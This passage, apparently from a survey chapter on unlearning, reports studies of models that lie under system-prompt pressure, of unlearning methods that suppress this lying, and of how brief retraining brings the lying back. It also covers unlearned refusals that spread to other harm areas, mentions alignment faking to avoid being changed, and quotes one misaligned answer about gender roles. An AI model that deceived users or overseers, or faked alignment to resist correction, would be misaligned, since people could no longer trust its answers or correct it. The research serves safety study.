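Unlearning can also target a behaviour rather than knowledge. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried this with deception, which they define as asserting something that the model does not hold to be true. One of their models had learned that Concorde was assembled in Filton, England, but endorsed a user's wrong guess when its system prompt told it to keep the user happy. Erasing the fact would not make this model honest, so Tang and Khanna wanted to stop it from giving false answers under such pressure.

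The researchers built the forget set from the models' own deceptive answers. They asked each question twice, once neutrally and once with a system prompt that rewarded a false answer, and kept the pair only if the model was truthful the first time and deceptive the second. Most were general-knowledge questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. The rest gave the model a role with a reason to misstate a fact. This produced 1,359 pairs for a version of DeepSeek's R1 and 2,760 for QwQ, both of which have 32 billion weights.

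They compared three main ways of using these pairs:

- NPO makes the deceptive answer less probable and does not specify a replacement.
- Distillation trains the model to give, under pressure, the answer and reasoning it gave to the neutral question.
- Their own method, PACT, uses the same honest answer but begins the reasoning with a sentence that notes the pressure and declines to follow it. It also trains on harmless uses of system prompts, such as keeping a secret or following a rule about format.

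The table gives results on new questions, with R1 first and QwQ second. The last column shows how often the models obeyed harmless instructions in the system prompt.

| Method | Deceptive answers (%) | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 / 66.6 | 28 / 27 | 82.4 / 94.2 |
| NPO | 25.0 / 2.5 | 25 / 18 | 82.6 / 96.6 |
| Distillation | 2.5 / 0.7 | 2 / 2 | 54.8 / 74.8 |
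| PACT | 2.5 / 1.0 | 25 / 28 | 81.4 / 93.6 |

Distillation nearly ended the deception but also taught the models to ignore their system prompts, a side effect that Tang and Khanna call context blindness. When a user asked about a surprise that the prompt had told the model to keep secret, the model often revealed it. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100 to 20 percent. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect this side effect, because their questions come without a system prompt.

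PACT avoided most of the damage, and the models kept their knowledge. Under pressure, QwQ answered 4.9 percent of the questions correctly before PACT and 73.1 percent afterwards, almost the same as without pressure. But the models became less willing to defer to users. When QwQ could not answer a question by itself and the user suggested the right answer, it agreed 82 percent of the time before PACT and 30 percent afterwards.

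PACT had only suppressed the deception, and brief retraining brought it back. Tang and Khanna retrained the PACT models for ten steps on deceptive answers, and an automatic check then flagged 59 percent of QwQ's answers as deceptive, up from 3 percent, and 79 percent of R1's, up from 7 percent. Retraining on deceptive answers to questions the models had not unlearned worked about as well. The same ten examples had much less effect on the original models, which then lied on only 31 to 44 percent of the questions they had previously answered honestly. Tests on the models' activations suggest that the network still detects the pressure but a late adjustment cancels its effect, so retraining only has to remove that adjustment.

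Adding a simulated attack to the distillation method made the models resist ten steps of retraining, but QwQ's protection failed at 25 steps. The addition also made the context blindness worse.

Nearly all this deception came from instructions to please the user. Tang and Khanna also tried to collect cases in which a model pretends to share its trainers' aims to avoid being changed, but found none they could use. That kind of deception is much closer to what the hospital robot's operators fear. A robot may mislead an engineer to protect its own plans without any instruction to do so, and there may be no neutral version of the situation to copy.

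### Misbehaviour in places nobody changed

Training a model to change one narrow behaviour can also change its other behaviours. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning could have the same effect. They wanted to make models stop refusing requests in one area, as a company might if it needed a medical chatbot to answer questions that a general one declines.

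They collected a model's refusals in that area and used NPO to make it unlearn them, so the model lost a behaviour rather than knowledge. They did this for requests about computer security and, separately, for a group of harmful requests they labelled "safety". The table shows how often a 7-billion-weight version of Mistral refused each kind of request. For the last column, they repeated the safety unlearning with refusals from the other areas as a retain set.

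| Kind of request | Original (%) | After unlearning security refusals (%) | After unlearning safety refusals (%) | Same, with retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
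| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Unlearning the safety refusals made the Mistral model far more willing to answer prompts about bias, which the forget set did not cover. The retain set fully restored its refusals about computer security but only partly restored those about bias. A Qwen model of the same size showed a similar pattern. General knowledge hardly changed (Mistral's MMLU score fell by about one point), so a knowledge test would have missed the problem.

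Mushtaq and colleagues compared the model's activations for different kinds of request before unlearning. Activations for safety requests overlapped with those for every other kind, while those for computer security requests mainly resembled the safety ones. The effects of unlearning spread in much the same way, which suggests that refusals can be entangled just as facts can. The researchers counted refusals, so "misalignment" here means answering a request that the original model would have declined. They did not find models that schemed or pursued their own goals. They also targeted refusals directly, so erasing facts about a company might not have the same effect. The risk is greater if operators make a robot unlearn a habit, such as refusing a stranger's orders that it can't check with its makers. The robot might then also stop refusing strangers who ask for controlled drugs.

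Keeping text about AI out of pretraining does not protect against this kind of spread. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one with good examples throughout and the filtered model, whose pretraining data contained very little about evil machines. After fine-tuning on the medical advice, the filtered model answered a question about gender roles by saying that society should strictly enforce them and that men should hold most decision-making power.
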